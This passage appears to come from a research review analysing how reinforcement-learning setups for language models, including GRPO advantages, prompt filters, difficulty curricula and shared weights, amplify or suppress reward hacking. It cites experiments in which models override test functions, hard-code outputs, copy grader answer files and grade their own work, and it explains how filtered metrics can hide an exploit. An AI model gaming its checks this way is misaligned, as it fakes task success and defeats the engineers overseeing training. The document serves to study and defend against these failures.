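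It ranked patterns that took hold above those that did not 99.3% of the time, compared with 97.4% for exposure, mainly because it gave lower scores to the patterns on easy problems. This was a secondary analysis, outside the study's five main tests.

Some training software has an option to skip the division by the standard deviation, which would reduce the difference but not remove it. An accepted rollout would then have an advantage of 1 − q, or 0.80 on the hard prompts and 0.35 on the easy ones. The exploit would still gain only if its false-positive rate exceeded q.

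The hard and easy problems came from two collections in different proportions, which is a confound. Within the larger collection, DeepScaleR, the judges also accepted far more responses to easy problems than to hard ones, so the difference in advantage does not depend on the mix. But Lyu and colleagues did not train on problems from a single collection, so some other difference between the collections could have contributed to the result.

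If difficulty is the main cause, an exploit in a mixed run should start on prompts that the model can rarely solve honestly. In the extreme case, the model fails every honest attempt, and the group adds nothing to the update until one rollout cheats successfully. That rollout then has an advantage of 2.47, and the others in its group have negative advantages. So it also matters how a prompt filter treats prompts with low pass rates.

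### Why starting rates do not settle the timing

A model that cheats more often at the start of training does not always reach a high rate of cheating sooner. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems, using models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In one set of environments, the model could cheat by writing its own version of the function that ran the tests, and in another by hard-coding the outputs of example tests shown in the prompt. The paper defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts cheated.

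In some comparisons, the model with the higher starting rate reached onset later. Runs from the same model also differed widely when Deng and colleagues changed the order of the prompts, the number of rollouts per prompt or the learning rate. Even runs with identical settings reached onset at different steps.

These results are consistent with those of Lyu and colleagues, who predicted which pattern would win within a single run. Patterns in the same run share a model, a learning rate and a set of prompts, so those factors largely cancel out of a comparison between them. This is not true across runs, where one model may start with more exploits than another but also with more honest solutions to compete with them.

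The effect of prompt order may have a similar explanation. Runs that moved from easy prompts to difficult ones reached onset earlier than runs with many of the other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order concentrated the difficult prompts late in training, where correct solutions were rarer and competed less with exploits the model had already found.

They also found that using more rollouts per prompt can make reward hacking start earlier, because a rare exploit is more likely to appear in a larger group. If a model cheats on a prompt 1% of the time, the chance of at least one exploit is 15% in a group of 16 rollouts and 47% in a group of 64, the smallest and largest group sizes in their experiments.

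Some prompts may also do more than others to spread an exploit. To study this, Deng and colleagues built a simulator that tracks how likely the model is to solve, hack or fail each prompt and estimates how a reward on one prompt changes behaviour on the others. They fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict onset for the larger one under eight combinations of settings. Its typical error was 11.3%. Predictions from five actual runs with the same settings had an error of 23.5%, because real runs vary so much.

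One of the prompts with the greatest estimated influence asked for the number of ways to colour a grid. In the example Deng and colleagues show, the model hard-coded the answers for three grid sizes and returned zero for all others. Such obvious hard-coding was at first much rarer than incorrect code that happened to pass the visible examples, but hard-coding later came to dominate training. An engineer who looked only for the most frequent failures would probably have overlooked the prompts that mattered most. The influence scores are estimates from a fitted model, so their accuracy depends on how well the model captures the links between prompts.

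### Exploits that are too rare to count

Measuring exposure requires estimating propensity, which is hard for rare behaviour. If an exploit never appears in 4,000 samples, its true rate could still be as high as 0.075%, or about six attempts in a step with 8,192 rollouts.

In a separate study, EleutherAI tracked how often a model used different exploits, starting from when each first appeared. The researchers generated programming problems, each with a checker vulnerable to one type of exploit and a hint revealing the flaw. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on examples of some types, then measured how often saved versions of the model used other types. This was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples, so no grader rewarded the exploits during training. The results therefore show how propensities can differ, but not how reinforcement would amplify them.

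At the first checkpoint, about 10,000 attempts produced only two exploits. In one, the model leaked information through an injected argument, and in the other it overrode the checker's logic. Four other types first appeared at checkpoint 25 or later. The table compares their rates with the rate for all types combined.

| Checkpoint | All exploit types | Four late types |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0% |
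| 15 | 0.45% | 0% |
| 25 | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 44 | 6.6% | 4.0% |
| 76 | 35% | 33% |
| 228 | 61% | 44% |

The late types were generally more complicated, and for a long time their measured rate did not indicate that they would become more common. By checkpoint 76, their rate had almost reached the average. An early audit that found none of these exploits would therefore have been a poor guide to the model's later behavior.

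The researchers tried to use importance sampling to estimate the exploit rates while exploits were still too rare to count. They started the model's reasoning with text that led towards an exploit and counted how often one followed. They then weighted each exploit by how likely the model was to write that text itself. At the first checkpoint, the estimate was about 100,000 times too low.

The failure suggests that exploits often begin by accident. The method had searched only for deliberate exploits, but in most early ones, ordinary reasoning seemed to lead by chance to code that fooled the checker. At checkpoint 15, the model's reasoning contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass" in 62.5% of exploits. By checkpoint 44, that share had fallen to 16.7%. If the same is true in reinforcement learning, a grader could start rewarding an exploit before the model's reasoning shows any sign of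 intent to cheat.

Trends in the estimates were more useful than their absolute values. The trends across the first two checkpoints perfectly separated six cases in which an exploit later became common from ten in which it did not. But eight of the ten came from models that the researchers had never trained to exploit anything, so the task was much easier than forecasting a real training run.

### How concentrated exploits are in finished models

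Tests of finished models also show whether cheating is concentrated in certain tasks, but they do not show which tasks it began on.

A single reward-hacking rate for a whole evaluation doesn't show how the hacks are distributed across tasks. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, found reward hacking in 18 of 789 samples from GPT-5. That 2.3% rate could come from occasional cheating on many tasks or constant cheating on a few. In *Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results*, a one-week student project, an earlier OpenAI model, o3, cheated in all ten runs of one task. Ten runs scored by a language-model judge are weak evidence, but they show how much the rate on a single task can differ from a pooled rate.

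Larger studies have found that cheating rates differ greatly between types of task. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), 17 models each attempted 38 tasks once and cheated in 105 of the 646 sessions, or 16%. The rate was 30.5% on tasks that resembled a research pipeline and 2.9% on tasks built around a specific problem. One task was to certify a model, and every model that ran it wrote its own evaluation and graded itself.

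*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Its judges classified 82.5% of decisions as reward hacking on tasks where the same entities appeared in the training and test data, but only 16.3% on tasks where the data contained no signal. Part of the difference comes from how hacking was defined. On the tasks without a signal, agents often read the test labels, but the judges were told not to count this as hacking unless the final submission used the leak.

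Cheating can also be spread fairly evenly across environments. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models, all released by 2025, on multi-step tasks that had honest solutions but also offered shortcuts. In one task, a model had to find certain records in a 50 MB log. An honest solution took about eight commands, but o3 found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader and copied it in two commands.

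Exploit rates differed only modestly between the benchmark's four families of tasks. For o3, the rate ranged from 7.5% on data pipelines to 14.5% on performance optimisation. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had the highest overall rate at 13.9%, it ranged from 12.1% to 15.8%. Thaman ran only ten instances of each family per model, so even these differences are uncertain. An engineer with separate figures for each family would have seen moderate cheating in all four.

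The same benchmark showed larger differences when divided by chain length. When Thaman linked tasks into chains, cheating was rare in chains of one or two steps and rose sharply at five. The fifth step was the first whose result the model could not check itself, because the grader tested it on hidden data. The jump appeared in all four families, so the type of step mattered more than the subject of the task.

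Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, with more data, tighter limits and more demanding checks but the same shortcuts. The median number of commands in an honest solution rose from 12 to 23. All 13 models cheated more often on the harder versions. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3, and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although an increase that small could be chance for a single model. If difficulty has the same effect during training, hard prompts would produce more attempts at an exploit and a larger advantage for each one that the grader accepts.

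## How prompt filters and adaptive curricula enlarge an exploit's share of training

As a model improves, more of its rollout groups have identical scores and add nothing to a GRPO update. Many training systems therefore use a prompt filter, a rule that keeps or drops prompts according to the model's current pass rate on them. Accepted exploits count towards the pass rate, so a filter treats a task the model passes only by cheating the same way as a task the model has partly learned.

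### Dropping groups with identical scores

A widely used filter is dynamic sampling, which comes from *DAPO*. Each training step has four stages:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and sample 16 rollouts for each.
2. Score the rollouts and discard every group in which all of them pass or all of them fail.
3. Add the remaining groups to a buffer, and return to the first stage if the buffer holds fewer than 512 groups.
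4. Calculate the advantages and update the model.

Yu and colleagues introduced the filter, which they call dynamic sampling, because the share of prompts that the model always solved kept rising during training, leaving fewer useful prompts in each batch and making the updates noisier. When they added it to their other changes, the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 42 to 50. Training with the filter reached the same performance sooner than without it, despite the extra rollouts. They explain that extra rollouts need not slow training much, because a few very long responses usually take up most of the generation time.

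Refilling the batch changes its composition. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 prompts (all numbers illustrative):

- 700 that the model always passes
- 200 that it never passes
- 80 that it sometimes solves honestly
- 20 that it passes only by cheating, which it does in some rollouts

The exploited prompts make up 2% of the dataset. The filter removes the first 900 prompts and leaves 100, of which 20 are exploited, so their share of the batch rises to 20%. In a batch of 512, this means about 102 exploited prompts instead of about 10. If e is the number of exploited prompts with mixed results and h is the number of honest ones, the general formula is:

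exploited share after filtering = e ÷ (h + e)

The size of the dataset does not appear in this formula, so an exploit can be rare overall and still fill much of the filtered batch. Its share also grows as the model learns other tasks. If the model masters 60 of the 80 honest prompts, the 20 exploited ones make up half of the batch, even if it cheats no more often than before.

The effect on learning is smaller than a tenfold increase suggests. Without the filter, the 900 prompts with identical scores have zero advantages, so the exploited prompts already supply 20 of the 100 groups that affect the update. The filter keeps that proportion but puts ten times as many such groups, both honest and exploited, into each update. To find them, the system has to sample about 5,120 prompts instead of 512, so the exploit is rewarded ten times as often per update but no more often per rollout generated.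 Even per update, the exploit probably spreads less than ten times as fast, because optimizers such as AdamW, which Yu and colleagues used, adjust for consistently larger gradients.

A KL penalty pulls the model back towards the reference model on every response in the batch, including those with zero advantage. Filtering out 90% of the prompts removes that pull on those prompts, which could make it easier for the model to drift. *DAPO* has no KL penalty, so its filtering does not have this effect.

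### Rare exploits and pass-rate bands

When an exploit is rare, a group often contains no successes, and the filter drops the group. Suppose the model never solves a prompt honestly but exploits it in 2% of rollouts. The chance of at least one exploit in a group of eight is 1 − 0.98^8, or 15%, so the filter discards the other 85% of groups. In the groups it keeps, only exploits are rewarded. About 93% of these groups contain exactly one exploit, which gets a large advantage because it is the only success. With 16 rollouts per prompt, as in *DAPO*, the chance of at least one exploit rises to 28%.

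Among tasks beyond the model's ability, the filter therefore keeps only groups in which the grader accepted an output it should have rejected. If the model sometimes exploits a flaw in 20 of 200 such tasks, all the reward from the 200 comes from those 20.

Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) use a stricter filter in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, keeping a group only if its pass rate falls within a band, such as 0.25 to 0.75. Their system samples the least-visited prompts first, generates rollouts, and replaces rejected groups until the batch is full. They tested several symmetric bands, from 0.1–0.9 to 0.4–0.6, and one-sided filters that removed only easy or only hard prompts. With symmetric filtering, average scores on five mathematics benchmarks rose by 4.2 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 4.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter model.

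The argument for a band is that a pass-or-fail reward varies most when the pass rate p is 0.5. Bae and colleagues derive a lower bound on the KL divergence between the starting model and the best policy for a prompt:

KL divergence ≥ p(1 − p) ÷ (2β²)

Here β is the weight of the KL penalty. They state the bound for any positive β, but it seems to hold only approximately, and only when β is large. At p = 0.9 and β = 1, their exact expression gives 0.035, which is below the bound of 0.045. The general point that models learn the most from prompts of middling difficulty is still reasonable, provided the grader is right. But if the grader rewards an exploit, a prompt that the model exploits in half of its rollouts appears ideal for training.

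The next table uses the same 1,000 prompts to show how the exploited share of the filtered batch changes as cheating becomes more common. It assumes groups of eight and a 50% pass rate on the 80 honest prompts.

| Exploit rate on the 20 prompts | Share of batch, dropping only identical scores | Share of batch, keeping 0.25 to 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 4.8% |
| 25% | 18.5% | 14.5% |
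| 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 90% | 12.5% | 4.8% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

While the exploit is rare, the band reduces its share of training to well below the original 2%. A group with one success in eight has a pass rate of 0.125, which is below the band's lower limit, so the filter discards most of the groups in which the exploit first appears. A lower limit may therefore help defend against exploits that begin as occasional successes on impossible tasks. It gives little protection if the model already cheats often, or if honest successes on the same prompt bring the pass rate into the band. A filter that removes only easy prompts doesn't provide this protection, because it keeps groups with a single success.

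Other systems return to the same prompts more often. *Prompt replay* (2026) stores the prompts with the strongest learning signal and mixes them with new ones later in training. In its experiments, accuracy initially rose faster than the baseline's, but the two eventually converged. Replay would probably bring back a prompt that the model exploits about half the time repeatedly, further raising that prompt's share of training.

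### Curricula that raise the difficulty

Instead of dropping easy prompts, a curriculum can replace them with harder versions. Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, describe how the company Zyphra did this while training a language model with about 8 billion parameters. One stage used 400 environments that could generate problems at different levels of difficulty. Before this stage, the researchers estimated the level in each environment at which the model would pass half the time, and started there. They then adjusted the level after each group of 16 rollouts:

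- If more than 70% of the rollouts passed, the difficulty rose by one level.
- If none passed, it fell by one level.
- Otherwise it stayed the same.

Only groups generated at the current level counted, so outdated results could not change the level. The run also used dynamic sampling. An earlier warm-up stage had been weighted towards hard problems, with past pass rates of at most 0.75.

An exploit that works at every difficulty level would disrupt this feedback. Once more than 70% of rollouts pass by cheating, the scheduler keeps raising the difficulty, and honest solutions become rarer. Washbourne and colleagues model the honest pass rate as a logistic curve that falls as problems get harder. If the curve has a scale of one level, the honest pass rate is 0.7% five levels above the point where it is 50%. By then, almost all the reward in that environment comes from the exploit.

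A less common exploit could still stop the difficulty from falling. If the model cheats successfully in 30% of its rollouts, all 16 fail only 0.3% of the time, so the scheduler almost never lowers the level, even if the model can no longer solve any of the problems. An engineer plotting the difficulty level would see it climb or hold steady, which looks like real ability. A high level isn't suspicious by itself, because Washbourne and colleagues found that the model could solve some environments beyond level 100.

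The training system also favoured the environments it had sampled least, which keeps their shares of the prompts roughly equal. This would limit how much an exploited environment's share could grow, although the exploit could still become dominant within that environment.

The second is the advantage formula, which divides by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. If only one of 16 rollouts passes, its advantage is 15, compared with 3.75 under standard GRPO. If half pass, both formulas give each passing rollout an advantage of about 1. Washbourne and colleagues chose this formula partly because it strengthens learning on harder prompts, but it strengthens learning from a lone exploit by the same amount. These effects follow from the training rules and are not evidence that ZAYA1-8B learned to cheat.

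Thaman's tests suggest that a curriculum could also increase cheating just by making tasks harder. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle, with opportunities to cheat built into each game. Each game had five levels, made harder by allowing fewer guesses, adding disks or shuffling the tiles more. For most models and games, the cheating rate rose with every level. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) also found that models trained with automatically checked rewards took more shortcuts on more complex tasks.

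In *Countdown-Code* (2026), every model tested cheated less on problems from LeetCode, a programming-practice site, than on the easier HumanEval benchmark. The highest cheating rate on LeetCode was 14%. The paper suggests that the harder problems also made the hack more difficult to carry out. This may explain the disagreement, since a game can become harder without becoming harder to cheat at. All of these measurements come from testing models rather than from changing the difficulty during training, but they suggest that a curriculum is most likely to encourage an exploit when it makes the task harder and leaves the loophole unchanged.

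### When every rollout cheats

As an exploit approaches a 100% success rate, the updates increasingly penalize the remaining failures. In a group of eight with seven exploits and one failed honest attempt, each exploit has an advantage of 0.35 and the honest attempt has an advantage of −2.47. The last stage of learning can therefore remove the honest attempts the model would need to learn the task properly.

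Once all eight rollouts cheat successfully, every advantage is zero and the filter drops the prompt. The prompt then neither strengthens nor weakens the exploit. Even an honest solution would not change this, because it would get the same score as the exploits. *Wrong the Same Way* points out that other prompts affect a hack only through the model's shared parameters. Unless training on those prompts changes its behavior, the model will keep cheating whenever it receives a similar task.

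*Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) adjusts the randomness of sampling according to each prompt's history, so that dropped prompts can produce varied results and contribute to training again. On an exploited prompt, this could make some attempts fail again. The group would then contain both successes and failures, and the update would reinforce the exploit once more.

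Pre-filter metrics still include the dropped prompt because they cover every group the model generates, while post-filter metrics cover only the groups used in the update. The table compares the two for the same 1,000 prompts, under the filter that drops only groups with identical scores.

| Exploit rate on the 20 prompts | Groups kept | Mean pass rate before filtering | Mean pass rate after filtering |
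|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.9% | 0.740 | 0.500 |
| 10% | 9.1% | 0.742 | 0.459 |
| 50% | 9.9% | 0.750 | 0.500 |
| 90% | 9.1% | 0.758 | 0.541 |
| 100% | 7.9% | 0.760 | 0.500 |

The pre-filter average rises by 0.02 and stays there. The post-filter average moves more while the exploit is spreading, first down and then up, but ends exactly where it began. An engineer who checked only post-filter metrics after the exploit had taken over would see no sign of it. Entropy and KL divergence have the same problem if the software calculates them after filtering, because the filter removes the prompts on which the model now cheats every time.

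Filtering prompts to a pass-rate band hides even more. If every group in the batch has a pass rate between 0.25 and 0.75, mean reward stays within that range however much the model learns or cheats, so it mostly reflects the filter's settings.

Post-filter metrics are more sensitive while an exploit is spreading, because the exploited prompts form a larger share of the batch. Once those prompts always pass, the filter removes them and only pre-filter metrics still include the exploit, although a change of 0.02 is easy to miss. The system has already generated and scored the discarded rollouts, so recording their results takes little extra work. It would also help to count groups whose rollouts all pass separately from groups whose rollouts all fail, particularly if the prompt's identity is recorded, so that engineers could inspect prompts that moved quickly from never passing to always passing.

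### Experiments that varied the difficulty

The closest experimental evidence comes from changing which problems are in the dataset. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on LeetCode problems. They told the model in each prompt that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its solution. If the model wrote its own function with that name, its version replaced the real tests. This loophole was open on every prompt.

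One experiment used three datasets of 992 problems each. The hard set excluded problems that the model had solved in all 16 attempts before training, which left a starting pass rate of 20%. The medium set was a random sample without that exclusion, with a starting rate of 38%. The easy set contained the 992 easiest problems, with a starting rate of 49%. The model was trained ten times on each set for 400 steps, with the data in a different random order each time. A run counted as reward hacking if exploits outnumbered correct responses or if the model's accuracy collapsed.

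Without a monitor to discourage cheating, all ten runs on the hard set ended in reward hacking, compared with six of ten on the easy set. With so few runs, that difference could be chance (an exact test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.09). Hacking also began about 70 steps later on average on the easy set, which is stronger evidence that the sets differ (reported p-value below 0.001).

The hard set resembles the output of a prompt filter because it leaves out problems that the model always solves. But Wong and colleagues applied this rule once, before training, whereas dynamic sampling applies it at every step. The hard set could also include problems that the model never solved, which dynamic sampling would drop until an exploit made one of them pass. And because the easy set favours easy problems, the comparison probably exaggerates the effect of switching on a filter.

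Wong and colleagues suggest that correct solutions on easier problems counteract the exploit by giving the model another way to earn reward. The easy set may also have slowed all learning, since more of its groups would have identical scores and add nothing to the update. When they extended the easy runs to 800 steps, hacking rates changed little. This favours their explanation, because the extra training should have let the exploit catch up if slower learning were the only cause.

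Deng and colleagues also used their simulator to search for orderings of the same programming problems that would delay hacking. In real training runs, the orderings it selected let the model train 96.6% longer before hacking took over. They also found that hacking began earlier when problems went from easy to hard, which is a concern for adaptive curricula because they move in the same direction. But Deng and colleagues fixed each order in advance, whereas with Zyphra's scheduler the exploit could influence which problems came next.

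No published experiment appears to have varied an online pass-rate filter while keeping the prompts and the loophole the same. The rise from 2% to 20% is therefore derived from the filtering rule, and nobody has measured how much the filter speeds up an exploit. A direct test could train the same model with and without the filter on a dataset with only a few exploitable prompts. It would have to compare exploit rates after equal numbers of updates and after equal numbers of rollouts, because a filtered run generates many more rollouts per update.

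## When training on other tasks suppresses or strengthens an exploit

The model is usually not cheating on most of the prompts in a batch. Training on those prompts can still make an exploit rarer or more common on prompts outside the batch, because the model uses the same weights for all of them.

### How an update on one prompt affects another

For any prompt and response, the gradient gives the direction in which to change the weights to make that response more likely. If two responses have similar gradients, reinforcing one also makes the other more likely. The kernel measures this similarity. To calculate it, multiply the two gradients weight by weight and add up the products. When a small update reinforces response B on one prompt, response A on another prompt changes as follows:

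change in log-probability of A ≈ step size × advantage of B × kernel(A, B)

Suppose a model has only two weights and the gradient of A is (2, 1). If the gradient of B is (1, 1), the kernel is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, so rewarding B also makes A more likely. If B's gradient is (1, −2), the kernel is zero and A does not change. If B's gradient is (−1, −1), the kernel is −3 and A becomes less likely. These effects on A reverse when B has a negative advantage.

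*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) similarly divides the influence of one training example on another into how similar the examples are and how strong the update is. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) applies this analysis to reinforcement learning. One part of the kernel depends on the model's features, the internal vectors from which it computes the next token. These are often alike even for unrelated texts, with an average cosine similarity (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated) of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B.

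Tomihari proves that, as long as no two feature vectors point in opposing directions, this part of a positive update favours the rewarded token over every other token on every prompt. If this part acted alone, rewarding a lone brace on one problem would tend to make a brace more likely on all of them. The rest of the kernel depends on how the features change, and can strengthen or counteract that tendency.

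### Exploits shared by few prompts and by many

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li and colleagues measured how sharing weights affects an exploit. For each of 64 multiplication problems, the grader accepted the correct product and one designated wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared the same designated wrong answer. At one extreme, the grader accepted a different wrong answer on every problem, and at the other it accepted a single one, such as 97, on all 64. It always accepted one of the 99 possible wrong answers to each problem, so its false-positive rate stayed the same.

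Before reinforcement learning, the model gave the correct answer 44% of the time, and hacks made up 12.8% of its accepted answers on an average problem. For each run, Li and colleagues chose the smallest learning rate that brought training reward close to its best value, as an engineer without an audit grader might. Training reduced the hack share to 2.5% and raised accuracy to 97.4% when each problem had a different accepted wrong answer. When all 64 problems shared the same accepted wrong answer, the hack share rose to 16.0% and accuracy rose to 84.0%.

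That 16.0% is an average over ten runs that ended between 2% and 56%, with a median of 11%, so it is unclear whether training amplified the shared exploit at this learning rate. Other settings gave a clearer result. The table shows the average change in the share of accepted answers that were hacks for three training methods: Adam (which adapts the step size for each weight), GRPO with groups of eight, and plain gradient descent.

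| Method | Learning rate | Wrong answer accepted on 1 problem | Wrong answer accepted on all 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| Adam | 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| Adam | 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| Adam | 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |
| GRPO | 0.001 | −0.098 | +0.623 |
| Plain gradient descent | 0.3 | −0.077 | +0.867 |

The widely accepted answer did better than the narrow one in every row and at every learning rate at which training converged. But whether either exploit grew or shrank depended on the learning rate. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.01, even the narrow exploits grew in all ten runs, so honest training on other problems does not reliably suppress them.

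To test whether shared weights caused the pattern, Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the starting model and trained each copy on that problem alone. The hack share then barely depended on how many problems accepted the same answer. The separate copies reached 95.9% accuracy when every problem accepted the same wrong answer.

Narrow exploits became about as rare in the separate copies, so sharing was not the main reason for the fall from 12.8% to 2.5%. Compared with separate copies, sharing cut the average odds of the hack against the correct answer by a factor of about 2.7 when each wrong answer worked on one problem, and raised them by a factor of about 8 when the same wrong answer worked on all 64.

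This also explains much of the difference between the two grader repairs that Li and colleagues compared. The better repair removed a wrong answer that the grader accepted on every problem, while the other removed errors that each affected only one problem. At the higher learning rate, they attribute about 32 of the 38 points of difference to sharing. At the lower rate, sharing accounts for only about 2 of the 8 points, an amount that could be due to chance.

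### When an exploit grows

An exploit gains probability on prompts where the grader accepts it and loses probability where the grader rejects it. If every prompt has the same pass rate, an accepted exploit has an advantage of 1 − pass rate, and a rejected one has an advantage of −pass rate (before any division by the standard deviation). How much each prompt contributes also depends on how often the model produces the exploit there and on the kernel:

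weight of a prompt = kernel × probability of the exploit on that prompt

Here the kernel compares the exploit on that prompt with the same exploit on the prompt of interest. Adding up the contributions gives the net push on the exploit:

net push = accepting weight × (1 − pass rate) − rejecting weight × pass rate

Li and colleagues show that an exploit grows when the accepting prompts' share of the total kernel weight exceeds the model's pass rate.

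Suppose there are ten prompts and every kernel value is 1 (all numbers illustrative). The next table gives four cases.

| Accepting prompts | Exploit rate on accepting prompts | Exploit rate on rejecting prompts | Pass rate | Weighted share | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 10% | 10% | 40% | 20% | −0.20 |
| 6 of 10 | 10% | 10% | 40% | 60% | +0.20 |
| 2 of 10 | 10% | 0.5% | 40% | 83% | +0.10 |
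| 2 of 10 | 10% | 0.5% | 90% | 83% | −0.02 |

When the exploit is accepted on two of the ten prompts and the model tries it equally often on all of them, the eight rejections outweigh the two acceptances and the exploit becomes less common. It becomes more common if it is accepted on six prompts, or on only two if the model rarely tries it on the others. In the last row, the model has become so good at the tasks that an accepted exploit scores barely above average, so even a few rejections make the exploit less common. The same exploit can therefore become more common early in a run and less common later.

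The condition does not include the grader's false-positive rate. One experiment varied this rate and the number of problems sharing a wrong answer, each eightfold. The number of problems sharing a wrong answer explained 43% of the variation in how much the hacks grew or shrank, and the false-positive rate explained 12%.

Li and colleagues also tested the condition directly. They trained a starting model to give one wrong answer about equally often on all 64 problems, then varied only the problems on which the grader accepted it. The shared model suppressed the exploit more strongly than a control that shared no parameters whenever the grader rejected the answer on some problems, even when it accepted the answer on half. In the main experiment, by contrast, the starting model already favoured each wrong answer on the problems where the grader accepted it. For an answer accepted on a quarter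 of the problems, 68% of its total probability was on those problems, so the problems where it was rejected had less influence.

### When gradients are not aligned

If the kernel between two prompts is zero, training on one does not affect the exploit on the other. Honest tasks then cannot suppress the exploit, and rewarding it on one prompt cannot spread it to the other. If the kernel is negative, penalising the exploit on one prompt makes it more common on the other, and rewarding it makes it less common. In the starting models that Li and colleagues used, 13% of the kernel values for the same wrong answer on two problems were negative, but these carried only 9% of the total weight.

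Exploits may be more likely than honest solutions to have similar gradients across tasks. When the wrong answer 97 earned reward on all 64 multiplication problems, its gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.29 across problems, compared with 0.03 for correct answers. The exploit required the same output every time, while the correct product varied. Overwriting test files in different repositories might likewise produce more similar gradients than fixing unrelated bugs, but nobody appears to have measured this in a large model.

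The condition also leaves out other ways that training on one prompt affects another. For example, learning correct answers changes parts of the model that also produce the exploit. Li and colleagues found these other effects to be about as large as the one the condition describes. The condition correctly predicted whether training on other prompts would raise or lower the exploit's odds against the correct answer for 93% of averages over problems, but for only 70% of individual problems. It is therefore a reasonable guide to the likely direction, but it cannot forecast what will happen on a given prompt.

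Evidence from language models suggests that very different tasks may barely interact. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on mathematics, science, logic and code. The weight changes from reinforcement learning had a cosine similarity of only about 0.00001 between tasks, compared with about 0.1 or higher for supervised fine-tuning. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) also finds that reinforcement learning causes less conflict between tasks than supervised fine-tuning does.

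Training on one task can still affect behaviour on another when the two tasks change the weights in nearly unrelated ways. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised science accuracy from 34.9% to 42.5%. They also compared only the total weight changes from training on honest tasks, and the gradients of a single exploit on two prompts could be much more alike.

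A task's effect on shared updates depends on the size of its gradients as well as their direction. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) found in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* that some tasks produce much larger gradients than others and bias the updates towards themselves, although performance on those tasks does not necessarily improve more. An exploited environment with large gradients could therefore influence training more than its share of the batch suggests, and unexploited tasks with small gradients could do little to counteract the exploit.

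### Honest tasks and the model's ability to tell prompts apart

In an illustrative set of 20 coding environments, only one accepts tampering with the tests. If the model tampers equally often in all of them and the kernel values are equal, the accepting environment has 5% of the weight. At a pass rate of 40%, training on the other 19 suppresses the exploit. The exploit would grow only if the model tampered more than about 13 times as often in the faulty environment as in each of the others.

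This restraint weakens as the model learns to recognise the faulty environment. Once all of its tampering happens there, on prompts that accept the exploit, the other environments have none to penalise. Adding honest tasks would then do little to remove the exploit, although training on them could still affect it by changing the shared weights in other ways.

Training on tasks that reject an exploit suppresses it only if the model sometimes solves those tasks and still sometimes tries the exploit on them. When pass rates differ between prompts, the downward push from a rejecting prompt is its kernel value × the exploit rate there × that prompt's own pass rate. The push is zero if the model never solves the prompt, because a rejected exploit then scores no worse than any other failure. It is also zero if the model always solves the prompt, because no exploits occur.

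*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes two experiments that show how much the effect of training on other tasks depends on whether the model can tell prompts apart. In one, an 8-billion-parameter model had to combine given integers into an expression equal to a target. It returned both its solution and the test file, so it could cheat by changing the tests. On half of the prompts, cheating earned no reward, and the model was told that the grader would ignore changes to the test file.

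The model could keep learning the game on the protected prompts while it cheated on the others. When Ward and colleagues tested models on a version of the game where cheating was impossible, all their training methods produced about the same performance. The methods had differed more when every training prompt allowed cheating.

The other experiment trained a 135-million-parameter model to sort lists of numbers. Ward and colleagues removed an instruction that marked the prompts where cheating earned nothing. The only remaining clue was that the lists in those prompts began with their largest number. The model did not use this clue and attempted the hack on both kinds of prompt, which prevented it from learning to sort at all.

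The sorting result can be consistent with the idea that rejection suppresses an exploit. If the model never sorts a protected list correctly, all its attempts fail and the group has zero advantage, so only the prompts that accept the exploit affect the update. An environment that rejects a hack may therefore offer no protection against it if the honest task is too hard or if the exploit has already displaced honest attempts.

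### Competition between rewards on the same response

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) gives a related account of why learning the intended task can delay an exploit. Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for training models, trained Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct to write short texts that met stated requirements, such as using no commas. The reward also included an undisclosed bonus for the word "silver". The table shows how long it took for half of the responses to contain "silver" under different ways of scoring the stated requirements.

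| Scoring of the stated requirements | Behaviour of that score | Steps to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Must pass every check | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Must pass any one check | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

Prime Intellect attributes the pattern to "competing gradients". When the model can still improve on the stated task, that task determines much of the update. When every response gets the same task score, only the hidden word makes their rewards differ. If the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation, even a tiny bonus produces a full-sized advantage.

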